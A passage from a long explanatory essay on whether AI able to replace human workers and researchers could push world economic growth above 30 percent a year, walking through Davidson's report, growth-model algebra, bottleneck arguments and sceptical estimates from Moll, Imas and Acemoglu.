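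The loop is powerful because people can share ideas without using them up. If the world had twice as many workers and tools, it could double its output. If it also had better ideas, every worker could use them, and output would more than double.

The economist Michael Kremer found some evidence for this in five regions that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their initial populations. Chance alone would produce that match one time in 120. But five regions are a small sample, and Davidson notes that Eurasia may have started with better plants and animals to domesticate.

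Around 1880, people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they became wealthier, a change known as the demographic transition. New ideas now made people richer instead of more numerous, which broke the loop. Growth at the frontier stopped accelerating soon afterwards, as the theory predicts. It didn't collapse, because the population kept growing and supplied enough extra researchers to make up for new ideas getting harder to find.

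AI that could replace human workers and researchers would restore the loop. People could spend some of the extra output on more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and more output. Davidson doesn't simply extend Roodman's curve, because he thinks models of this kind stopped applying when population stopped responding to output, and would apply again only if AI did the work that additional people would have done.

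This explanation fits both the acceleration and the steady growth that followed. But the fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be, because economists built the fall in birth rates into these models after it had happened. Davidson says growth might have stopped accelerating for another reason, such as research getting harder more quickly, though he thinks this less likely.

### Three stories and a survey

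Davidson groups the possible forecasts into three stories. The standard story extends the pattern since 1900, and its forecasts range from a marked slowdown to a rise to about 4 percent a year. The explosive growth story extends the acceleration of the past ten thousand years, which leads to a forecast of 30 percent growth by 2100. According to the ignorance story, nobody understands growth well enough to trust either forecast.

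Judging by the two trends alone, Davidson would give more weight to the standard story for the next few decades, because its data are recent and reliable, and more to the explosive story over longer periods. He would neither expect explosive growth by 2100 nor rule it out. Under the feedback theory, the choice between the stories depends mostly on whether AI can replace human workers. If it can, he leans towards the explosive story, and if not, towards a version of the standard story in which growth slows.

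Most economists who project output to 2100 don't consider explosive growth. Davidson found that their models usually assume that frontier technology improves at a constant rate, or that growth fluctuates around a fixed average. In two models of the second type, 30 percent growth would be more than 25 standard deviations from the mean. This result follows from the modellers' assumptions, so it is weak evidence about whether the pattern could change.

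Experts who can use their own judgement are better evidence. Davidson relies on a survey that Christensen and colleagues published in 2018, which asked economists about average yearly growth in world output per person until 2100. The combined forecast had a mean of 2.1 percent and a standard deviation of 1.1. According to Davidson's main text, every expert was 90 percent sure that the average would be below 5 percent (an appendix puts the limit at 6). He considers this the strongest evidence for the standard story, but gives three reasons for caution:

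- The experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant someone who had studied the subject without specialising in it.
- The survey showed them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and asked a warm-up question about recent American growth. It didn't mention the longer acceleration or advanced AI.
- It didn't ask about explosive growth, or about any outcome that an expert considered less than 10 percent likely.

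A low average growth rate can also include a few years of explosive growth. If output per person grew by 2 percent a year for 75 years and then by 30 percent a year for five, the average over the 80 years would be about 3.6 percent. An expert could therefore be 90 percent sure of an average below 5 percent and still expect explosive growth in the 2090s. The experts probably didn't have this in mind, but their answers are consistent with it.

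### Growth outside the observed range

Growth of 30 percent a year for the whole world would far exceed even China's catch-up boom, which averaged 9.5 percent a year between 1979 and 2018. Davidson argues that this gap doesn't rule it out, because the same reasoning would have led someone in 1750, when growth had never exceeded 0.3 percent, to wrongly rule out 3 percent.

Jones accepts that growth rose enormously but objects to measuring the rise as a ratio. Growth is now about 3 percent, so it has risen tenfold if early growth was 0.3 percent, a hundredfold if it was 0.03 percent, and infinitely if it was zero. History could then be a precedent for 300 percent growth or for infinite growth. In every case, growth rose by about 3 percentage points, so Jones thinks the record shows only that growth can rise by that much.

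In his reply to Jones, Davidson imagines an economist in 1600 who follows this advice. Growth has risen by only 0.3 percentage points so far, so the economist concludes that a rise of 3 points has no precedent, but turns out to be wrong. Davidson also suggests counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, which would exclude arbitrarily low starting rates. But he agrees that the ratio is sensitive to the ancient data, so he gives it less weight.

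A forecaster who used Jones's rule in 1600 would have been wrong, but so far, so would one who expected rapid acceleration to continue after 1900. The ratio argument is useful against someone who dismisses 30 percent growth out of hand, but it gives little reason to expect such growth without a cause, such as AI that can replace workers.

### Looking for early signs

Manufacturing was already growing much faster than the rest of the economy before the Industrial Revolution noticeably affected total output. If 30 percent growth were close, some sector that could come to dominate the economy should already be growing that fast. The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of approaching explosive growth in American data on productivity, wages, prices and capital. Five of his seven tests pointed away from it. The other two pointed towards it, but the trends were so slow that it would arrive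 only around 2100.

Davidson accepted this as evidence against explosive growth before 2040, but not against explosive growth later in the century. Nordhaus's data ended in about 2014 and covered information technology as a whole, so a small, fast-growing field might not have shown up in them. Davidson suggested that machine learning might be such a field, and cited a forecast that the deep learning market would grow by 42 percent a year between 2017 and 2023.

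The case for an early sign of explosive growth is stronger now. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the AI sector grew by about 145 percent in 2025, far above the 30 percent threshold even without adjusting for quality. But the sector's output was still less than 1 percent of American GDP, and many small sectors grow quickly for a few years without changing the total.

### How long could it last?

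Jones considered 30 percent growth very unlikely, partly because 25 years of it would, by his estimate, make people about 1,000 times richer (exact compounding gives about 700). Americans today are about 100 times above the starvation level, so he compared this to repeating all of humanity's progress ten times over within a generation.

Davidson answered that this understates past progress, because for most of history better technology supported more people instead of making them richer. He preferred to say that ten years of 30 percent growth would bring as much technological progress as the last hundred years. Jones conceded part of the point but replied that a century of such growth would multiply income by 250 billion. He found a limited period of it, such as a decade, more plausible.

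Jones also doubted that the world could rebuild itself fast enough. Transport much better than air travel would require new vehicles and routes, and would make airports, aircraft and pilots' skills worthless. Pilots and the owners of airports and aircraft would try to block it, as threatened workers and businesses already do at ordinary rates of growth.

In response, Davidson looked for ways to grow without replacing so much infrastructure. Average world income is about $10,000 a year, and some people consume more than $1 million a year. Raising everyone to $1 million would be a 100-fold increase, enough for nearly 18 years of growth at 30 percent, and Davidson thought it wouldn't need much new infrastructure. This is hard to accept, because $1 million a year buys large houses, frequent flights and a lot of other people's time. Providing those for everyone would take an enormous amount of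 building, even if robots supplied the labour.

Jones also pointed out that many countries fail to use technology that already exists, because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and he saw no argument that AI would fix this. Davidson replied that some of the income gap comes from a shortage of skills, which AI could supply. As evidence, he noted that skilled people who move to poor countries typically earn high salaries there.

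Davidson's other example, expert advice from AI in medicine, law, teaching and business, requires little construction. Jones thought bottlenecks elsewhere would soon limit the gains. He calculated that even if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. For the same case, Davidson used what he understood to be a standard assumption and got a fourfold rise. A 50 percent rise is enough for less than two years of 30 percent growth, and a fourfold rise is enough for about five.

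### Davidson's probabilities

The 10 percent that Davidson gives explosive growth by 2100 is only a lower bound. An appendix to his report gives his best guesses, which refer to growth in world output per person:

| Growth per person during the rest of the century | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years, starting before 2100 | about 30% |
| Above 5% for more than 20 years, but never explosive | about 8% |
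| Average of 1.5–5%, with no large acceleration | about 25% |
| Below 1.5% on average, with no large acceleration | about 40% |

The figures add up to slightly more than 100 percent because he rounded them. He says they are "not at all robust" and that on another day he might have put the probability of explosive growth anywhere between 15 and 60 percent.

Slow growth is the most likely single outcome in the table. Over the past 80 years the number of researchers has grown exponentially, but output per person at the frontier has grown at only a constant rate. The United Nations expects population growth to slow this century, so the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too, which would slow the growth of new ideas. Davidson estimates about a 65 percent chance that growth will fall below 1.5 percent without AI that can replace people.

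Davidson's estimate of the chance of explosive growth comes mainly from multiplying three probabilities. He gives a 45 percent chance that by 2080 AI will be able to do any task that a top human worker could do remotely. If it can, he thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it would tend to cause explosive growth, and a 75 percent chance that no unexpected bottleneck would prevent this. The product is 27 percent, and other possible causes of explosive growth, such as copying human minds onto computers, add about one percentage point.

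The historical argument mainly affects the 80 percent. A reader who distrusted the ancient data and the feedback theory enough to halve that figure would still put the chance of explosive growth from AI at about 14 percent. The 45 percent, which dates from 2021, matters just as much. A reader who thought AI's progress since then justified raising it to 80 percent, and who accepted the other two judgements, would put the chance at about 48 percent.

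## Working out when automation makes growth explode

Growth theory provides most of the support for Davidson's view that AI able to do any remote job would tend to cause explosive growth. In nearly all the standard models, growth accelerates without limit once machines can do every kind of work. Economists disagree more about what happens when machines can do most work but not all of it.

### Why adding machines isn't enough today

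Take an economy that makes output *Y* with capital *K* (machines, buildings and computers) and labour *L*:

$$Y = A K^{1/3} L^{2/3}$$

*A* stands for technology, and the exponent of one third is roughly capital's share of income. Extra capital adds less to output when there are no extra workers to use it, as when a single driver gets a second excavator. If capital doubles and the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 26 percent, because 2<sup>1/3</sup> is 1.26.

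Suppose people invest a quarter of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. If capital is worth three times yearly output, it grows by 0.25/3 − 0.05, or 3.3 percent a year, and output grows by a third of that. Wear rises in proportion to capital, but output grows more slowly. When capital reaches five times yearly output, all investment goes to replacing worn-out capital. Growth then stops, with output 29 percent higher than at the start.

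Real economies keep growing because technology improves as well. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek's 2023 review of the theory (revised in 2025), describes labour as the bottleneck. Because an economy can accumulate machines but not workers, the most profitable technology is usually the kind that makes each worker more productive. This kind has improved by about 2 percent a year in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution.

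### Machines that replace workers completely

Now suppose machines can do everything that workers do. Each new excavator comes with its own driver, so doubling the machines doubles output. Economists call this constant returns to capital. Human labour soon adds a negligible share of the total, which leaves

$$Y = AK.$$

*A* is now the yearly output of one unit of capital, or, in Trammell and Korinek's reading, the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. If people invest a share *s* of output and a fraction *d* of capital wears out, the capital stock gains *sAK* and loses *dK*. Dividing by *K* gives the growth rate of capital, and therefore of output:

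$$g = sA - d$$

Growth no longer fades, because nothing in this formula falls as capital accumulates, but it isn't necessarily fast. With *s* at 0.25, *d* at 0.05 and yearly output at a third of the capital stock (*A* = 1/3), as in the earlier example, growth is 3.3 percent, about the world's current rate. For growth of 30 percent, *A* has to be 1.4, which is 4.2 times as high. A machine would then produce output worth its own cost in under nine months instead of three years.

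| Yearly output per unit of capital | Growth if people invest 25% | Growth if people invest 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| 0.7 | 12.5% | 30% |
| 1.4 | 30% | 65% |

These figures are only an illustration, because today's ratio of output to capital is measured with people working alongside machines, and nobody knows what it would be for machines working alone. The formula still shows that full automation can happen without 30 percent growth. Trammell and Korinek call AI transformative if it lets capital drive growth on its own, and AI could meet that definition while the economy grew by 3 percent.

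Erdil and Besiroglu give one reason capital might become four times as productive, using a model without any technical progress. In the model, people can invest in building AI workers, which add to the labour force. They find that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI that does an average worker's job costs less than about $150,000 × *s*<sup>10/7</sup>, where *s* is the share of output invested. They put the cost at roughly $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware and an estimate that the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At that cost, investing 20 percent of output is enough, and many countries already do so.

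This result assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain and that AI can do both physical and office jobs. If an AI worker with its robot body cost $60,000, people would have to invest about 53 percent of output to reach the same growth. Erdil and Besiroglu also found that delays of a few years between investing and getting working machines lowered growth only slightly.

Growth accelerates if *A* keeps rising. Starting from the first row of the table with a quarter of output invested, growth would reach 30 percent after about 49 years if *A* rose by 3 percent a year, and after 15 years if it rose by 10 percent. Trammell and Korinek show that although people might save less as they get richer, under the usual assumptions saving can't fall fast enough to prevent the acceleration. Saving could fall that fast only if people became ever less willing to give up consumption now for more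 later.

Full automation may also arrive without a breakthrough. If it is possible to build a machine that does everything a worker does, however expensive, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. This argument implies that the fast regime will probably come at some point, but we can infer little from recent growth about when.

People would notice less of the growth if machines could build more machines but still needed human help to produce what households consume. In a special case that Trammell and Korinek work through, consumption then grows much more slowly than capital. If capital's exponent in making consumer goods is one third, 30 percent growth in machines brings only about 9 percent growth in consumption.

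The other qualification is land and natural resources, which nobody can accumulate. If they earn a constant 5 percent of income, the conversion formula for total factor productivity (TFP) gives long-run growth of *g<sub>TFP</sub>*/0.05. TFP growth of 1 percent would then bring output growth of 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent today. But with the investment and wear rates used above, and output starting at a third of capital, growth would take about 80 years to reach even 10 percent. Fast growth within a few decades would require a jump in the productivity of capital, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's case of cheap AI workers.

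### Why ideas get harder to find

So far technology has improved by itself. In most modern growth models, research produces the improvement:

$$g_A = c\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

Here *g<sub>A</sub>* is the growth rate of technology, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The exponent *β* is above zero if each further improvement takes more effort than the last, which is what the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" means.

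For technology to grow at a steady rate, *R<sup>λ</sup>* has to rise as fast as *A<sup>β</sup>*. Technology then grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as research effort. This ratio, *r*, measures the long-run return to research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, puts it at about one third for the American economy. At that value, research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep technology growing by 1 percent. Each time technology doubles, keeping the same growth rate takes eight times as much research.

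As long as people do the research, the number of researchers can't outgrow the population forever. In Davidson's account, growth stopped accelerating after birth rates fell because the inputs that could still accumulate, capital and technology, didn't have increasing returns on their own.

### The condition for accelerating growth

If machines can do research, people can buy research effort with output, and the feedback returns. Suppose that both capital and research effort double. If capital has an exponent of *a* in making output, the extra capital multiplies output by 2<sup>*a*</sup>. The extra research eventually multiplies technology, and so output, by 2<sup>*r*</sup>. Together they multiply output by 2<sup>*a*+*r*</sup>, which is more than a doubling if

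$$a + r > 1.$$

When this holds, each doubling of the inputs produces more than enough output to support the next doubling, so growth speeds up. In the equations, output becomes infinite by a definite date, as in Roodman's curve. When the sum is below 1, each doubling produces too little to support the next, and growth fades unless the population grows.

Erdil and Besiroglu state the condition in an equivalent form. With Bloom's estimate of 0.32 for *r*, growth accelerates if *a* is above 0.68. The usual argument that *a* equals 1 under full automation is that a second copy of every factory, with its robots, should make as much as the first.

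| What machines can do | Exponent on capital | Return to research needed |
|---|---|---|
| Research only, with labour a strict bottleneck in production | 0 in the long run | above 1 |
| Research only, with capital's exponent fixed at one third | 0.33 | above 0.67 |
| Research and production, with 5% of income going to land | 0.95 | above 0.05 |
| Research and production, with no fixed input | 1 | above 0 |

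Bloom's estimate is far too low for the first two rows and easily high enough for the other two. How much harder ideas get is the central question if machines take over research alone. It matters little once machines have taken over production, because even a large error in Bloom's estimate would then make no difference.

### Automating research alone

AI may well take over research before it can run farms and building sites, since research produces information, which AI can already do. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research has a much less certain effect on growth than automating production. The effect could be modest, or more explosive than anything that follows from automating production alone.

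In the modest version, if *r* is one third and production needs labour, automated research raises long-run technology growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology growth rises from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

Growth could still surge temporarily. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human ones. Their computing capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. If all research effort grew at that pace and *r* were one third, technology would eventually grow about 30 percent a year for as long as the pace lasted. It couldn't last indefinitely, because people still have to build the chips and the factories that make them. But information-processing equipment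 accounts for less than 2 percent of American GDP, so spending on it could grow a lot. The surge might also last long enough for the virtual researchers to invent the robots that automate production.

The return to research might also be higher for machines than for people. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that Bloom's figure is too low because average ability fell as more people went into research. Their corrected estimate is about 0.6, and adding an *a* of one third gives 0.93, still just short of 1. A laboratory could avoid the fall in ability by running many copies of its best AI. An AI system can also grow larger, whereas adding people means adding separate brains that communicate slowly.

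In the fields closest to AI, estimated returns are higher still. Chip efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the number of people working to improve it, which would put *r* near 5. For AI software, *r* appears to be a little above 1. If these were the only technologies that mattered, automating research would easily be enough to make growth explode. But the chip estimate may be too high, because some of the progress attributed to the industry's own researchers may have come from optics, chemistry and other fields.

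Trammell and Korinek also take seriously models that suggest growth may not explode. If experiments have to happen one after another, technical progress may have a maximum speed that no number of researchers can exceed. Research may also depend on information that only the wider economy produces, such as how a product fails when customers use it. Incentives could be an obstacle too, because an inventor profits only until someone else invents something better. If inventions came fast enough to wipe out that profit, firms would stop paying for research.

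Existing data can't easily separate these possibilities. Bloom's method estimates the ratio of *λ* to *β*, which can be the same whether both numbers are high or both are close to zero. If both are close to zero, even adding many researchers barely changes growth.

### Bottlenecks

Full automation is an extreme case. To see what happens when some work still needs people, divide today's output into two groups of tasks, one that AI can do and one that it can't, and let *m* be the share of spending on the first group. A standard way to combine them is

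$$Y = \left[(1-m)\,X^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + m\,Z^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where *Z* is the output of the tasks AI can do and *X* is the output of the rest, both relative to today. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one can stand in for the other. If it is 0.5, a 10 percent fall in the relative price of one group leads buyers to use only about 5 percent more of it relative to the other.

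At 0.5, with spending split equally between the two groups, the formula becomes much simpler:

$$Y = \frac{1}{0.5/X + 0.5/Z}$$

If AI doubles *Z* and *X* stays at 1, output rises by a third. A tenfold rise in *Z* brings output to 1.82 times its starting level, and an infinite rise would double it. If that doubling took ten years, output would grow about 7 percent a year, and growth from this source would then stop. If it took two years, output would grow 41 percent a year, enough to meet Erdil and Besiroglu's one-year definition of explosive growth but not a rule that requires three years in a row.

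The Baumol effect appears in the same calculation. After the tenfold rise in *Z*, the tasks AI can do account for only 9 percent of spending, down from 50, because they have become so cheap. Tasks that improve slowly take the other 91 percent, so further progress in the tasks AI can do hardly affects total growth.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the slow tasks "weak links", after the idea that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. This is Charles Jones, a different economist from the Benjamin Jones who reviewed Davidson's report. They give a general formula for the ceiling when the elasticity is below 1:

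$$\frac{Y_{\text{max}}}{Y_{\text{today}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-m}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Share of spending that AI makes unlimited | Ceiling at *σ* = 0.3 | Ceiling at *σ* = 0.5 | Ceiling at *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the size of the software industry) | 1.01 times today's output | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (roughly all cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
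| One half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

There is no ceiling at an elasticity of 1 or more, but Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Most studies of how easily capital replaces labour find values below 1, with an average of about 0.3 in one large review and 0.4 to 0.7 in other recent work. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks is lower still, because part of the measured substitution comes from machines taking over whole tasks. They also note that the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even though the number of transistors on a chip has risen 50-million-fold since the 1970s. This is what one would expect if bottlenecks elsewhere were limiting the gains from computing power.

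Both pieces of evidence come from a period when computers did only certain kinds of work. They are good evidence about what happens when one group of tasks becomes very cheap, but weaker evidence about whether AI will leave any large group of tasks unautomated.

The formula also assumes that the output of the other tasks stays the same, which makes the ceiling too low if workers can change jobs. Suppose AI takes over the tasks that employed half of all workers, and those workers are just as good at the remaining tasks. *X* then doubles as well, so at an elasticity of 0.5 output rises fourfold instead of twofold, or about 15 percent a year over ten years. Davidson gives the same fourfold figure in his exchange with Benjamin Jones. Retraining programmers as electricians or nurses would take time, and some would never be as good at their new jobs, so the true figure for a given elasticity probably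 lies between the two estimates.

### Automating one task after another

A fixed line between the two groups of tasks is unrealistic, because automation keeps moving it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that has been going on for more than 200 years. Their model helps explain how growth stayed steady while people automated so much work.

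Imagine that machines take over half of the tasks people still do. The same number of workers can now concentrate on half as many tasks, so each of those tasks gets twice as much labour. Because the remaining tasks were the bottleneck, total output rises. In effect automation makes workers more productive, even though it consists of replacing them. If people automate a constant fraction *x* of the remaining tasks each year and there is plenty of capital, output per worker grows at about

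$$g \approx \frac{x}{1-\sigma}.$$

Growth is steady as long as *x* is steady. Automating new tasks raises the share of spending on machines, while machines getting cheaper lowers it. These two effects balance, so an economy can automate nearly everything and still grow at an ordinary rate.

The same formula implies that, at an elasticity of 0.3, 30 percent growth would require people to automate roughly 17 percent of the remaining human tasks every year. That is about ten times the rate of 1.7 percent a year that Jones and Tonetti estimate for American businesses since 1950. They estimate that people still did about 19 percent of tasks in 2023, and at the faster pace that share would fall to 3 percent in ten years. Investment would also have to keep up, because if automation ran ahead of the supply of machines, workers and machines would compete for the same tasks, and growth would again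 depend on how fast the number of machines could grow.

Growth explodes if machines eventually do every task. If they can never do 5 percent of tasks, output still rises by the multiples in the last row of the table, but growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume this rate is 0.5 percent a year. Their examples of tasks that stay out of reach include running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Trammell and Korinek doubt that new kinds of work could keep people indispensable forever, since people have only so many abilities and a machine with all of them could do any new job as well.

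### What the 2026 models add

Jones and Tonetti add measurements to this theory, along with a model in which automation speeds itself up. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from moving more tasks to machines. They calculate that 87 percent of later TFP growth would have been lost if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950.

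To get these numbers, Jones and Tonetti partly relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which of a long list of tasks people had automated in each decade. They call this step "heroic" and label the draft preliminary. The results are sensitive to the estimated rate of automation. If the true rate was half the estimate, the lower bound on the gap between machines and people drops from 3.6 points to 0.1.

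In their model, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They sum up the strength of this loop in a single number, *Φ*. Above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, and with *n* for population growth, output per person settles at

$$g = \frac{\Phi\, n}{1-\Phi}.$$

When they fit the model to American business as a whole, *Φ* is 0.95. With population growth of 1 percent, that implies long-run growth of 19 percent a year, although the economy takes a very long time to approach that rate. A small error in *Φ* changes that rate a lot. A *Φ* of 0.90 would give 9 percent, and 0.97 would give 32 percent. If all machines improved as fast as those in the computer industry, *Φ* would be about 2 and growth would explode, but only after the last weak links were gone, which takes decades in their simulation.

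Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains the delay with an example from research. A computer can invert a matrix instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He adds that the risks may arrive before the gains, because speeding up the economy requires improving nearly every link, while someone who wants to cause harm, for example by hacking a virology laboratory, has to break only one. This gives a basis in economic theory for Kokotajlo's worry that growth would come too late to serve as a warning.

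The other new model, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one research sector makes research in other sectors more productive. In the economic loop, higher output funds more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

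A simplified example shows why the links between sectors matter. Suppose the number of virtual researchers depends on chip quality multiplied by software quality, and the return to research is 0.6 in each field. Neither field could sustain acceleration alone, since its return is below 1. But a tenfold increase in research effort eventually makes both chips and software four times as good, which multiplies the number of virtual researchers by 16. The two returns add up to 1.2, which is above 1, so growth accelerates. An economist who measured each field separately could wrongly conclude that no explosion was possible.

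Automation outside AI research therefore doesn't have to be complete for the loop to cause explosive growth. In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation in other sectors produce explosive growth within a few years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if task automation advances fast enough.

The two 2026 models come closest to disagreeing directly on that "if". Jones and Tonetti project a slow acceleration from past rates of automation, while Davidson and colleagues project a fast one from recent trends in AI. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones and Tonetti, Bayesian Investor also expects much faster growth than they do, because he or she expects automation to come earlier. All of them accept that unautomated tasks hold growth back, so measuring how quickly those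 tasks are now being automated is most likely to settle the argument.

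## Checking what could hold growth below the threshold

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) believe that AI's abilities are already exploding and will continue to. Yet they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies for the next 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. They have also bet money against growth of 15 percent. They were responding to people such as Dario Amodei, who has said that AI could bring growth of 10 to 15 percent, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay *Situational Awareness* mentions 30 percent and beyond.

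Moll and Imas accept that nothing in standard growth theory rules out such figures. A textbook model with harmless-looking numbers can produce an explosion. But they argue that these models quietly assume five things, all of which have to hold:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines make, instead of moving their money to things that still need human work or scarce materials.
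- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

They also suggest asking how rich we will be in 15 years before naming a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich would take growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich would take 16.6 percent. At 30 percent, we would be 51 times as rich. This is a good way to avoid taking growth rates lightly, but a startling total isn't in itself evidence that machines couldn't produce it.

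In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu instead considered whether gross world product (GWP) would grow by more than 30 percent in some year before 2100 if AI could do nearly all work, and judged this about as likely as not. Both pairs could be right, since growth could stay at 4.5 percent until 2041 and explode in the 2070s. An obstacle that supports Moll and Imas might therefore delay explosive growth without undermining Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion.

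### How fast automation spreads

Slow automation can do more than postpone explosive growth. If the gains arrive gradually enough, growth may never reach 30 percent at all. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of output rising 10,000-fold over 80 years, which is only about 12 percent a year. The same arithmetic for other cases shows how long the transition can take:

| Total rise in output | Longest transition that averages 30% a year | Average growth over 40 years |
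|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 8 years | 5% |
| 32 times | 13 years | 9% |
| 100 times | 18 years | 12% |
| 10,000 times | 35 years | 26% |

The two smallest rises come from cases where bottlenecks are severe and people still have to do 25 or 10 percent of today's tasks.

Erdil and Besiroglu think the slowest plausible transition would take about 30 to 40 years. That would keep average growth below 30 percent in most of these cases, but they expect most of the growth to come at the end. If machines take over 1 percent of the original tasks every year, output rises slowly at first and then extremely fast, because the last tasks to be automated are the last bottlenecks. This reply works only if machines eventually take over every task.

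Past technologies such as electricity took decades to spread. AI software can reach millions of users much faster, but most jobs involve some physical work. Understanding AI argues that automating every remote job probably wouldn't cause explosive growth on its own. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction* argues that even doubling productivity would be groundbreaking. A doubling over 15 years would fit Moll and Imas's baseline.

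Unreliable AI would also spread slowly. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if models keep inventing facts, people will have to supervise them wherever accuracy is important, and that firms worried about losing control may deliberately build less independent systems. They think this is unlikely to block explosive growth, but they don't find it absurd that people would have to keep doing a quarter of all tasks for such reasons.

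### Acemoglu's low estimate

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by only 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the four numbers he multiplied:

$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 \approx 0.0066$$

Acemoglu estimates that AI could affect tasks making up 20 percent of GDP and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those, so AI changes less than 5 percent of the economy. Automation saves firms 27 percent of the cost of those tasks, and labour's share of the value is 53.5 percent. Multiplying the four figures gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with 60, 50, 40 and 57 percent and got 6.8 percent, about ten times as much. Changing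 only the share of affected tasks from 20 to 60 percent would triple Acemoglu's result to 2 percent.

AI's progress since 2024 makes the 20 percent hard to defend as a central estimate for the coming decade. A technology that proves famous conjectures and writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories can probably affect much more office work than that. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 percent for a similar quantity in its modest scenario, and 30 and 50 percent in the other two. Rapidly falling AI prices should also make it profitable for firms to automate a larger share of the affected tasks. American productivity growth recently rose from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year. If AI caused even a tenth of that rise, it has already matched Acemoglu's annual figure, though nobody has shown that it caused that much.

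Acemoglu remains sceptical. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he writes that current models undoubtedly have impressive capabilities, but that laboratories may be creating "distorted intelligence" that lacks the general, well-adapted character of real intelligence. If so, firms might use AI for less than its test results suggest.

His formula can't show that explosive growth is impossible, because it gives growth far below the 30 percent threshold whatever numbers go into it. If AI affected every task and firms automated all of them, his cost savings would imply a gain of only 14 percent over ten years. Even if the automated tasks cost nothing, the gain would be 54 percent, or 4.4 percent a year. The formula is an approximation for small changes, and it leaves out robots that build more robots and AI that speeds up research, which the explosive growth models depend on.

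### Regulation

Governments could restrict large training runs, ban AI from working unsupervised in courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to keep data from developers. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to block explosive growth, because the rules would have to last for decades and cover most of the world.

Restrictions on training would also get harder to enforce as algorithms improve. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from computer vision that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given performance every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, the computation needed would fall by a factor of between 180 and 10,000 over ten years. The human brain also shows that human-level performance doesn't in principle require a warehouse of chips.

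Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. Arms control slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but didn't stop it. As a historical example, they cite England, which from the 1780s tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export machines. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and by the 1840s Parliament had abandoned the policy.

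The English case is good evidence that countries can't keep a valuable technology to themselves. It is weaker evidence about domestic rules on using AI, which are easier to enforce because a hospital can't easily hide that a machine is treating its patients. Such rules could hold back the sectors where most people work, even if every government had access to the same models. But a large country that allowed more automation would grow faster and account for a growing share of world output, which would give its rivals a strong reason to copy it. Regulation would therefore probably only delay explosive growth, unless nearly every large economy kept it in place indefinitely.

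### Work that people keep for people

Moll and Imas's spending condition concerns the bottlenecks that remain after automation makes some things cheap. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient, gives an example in which AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't improve construction, and the economy might only double in size.

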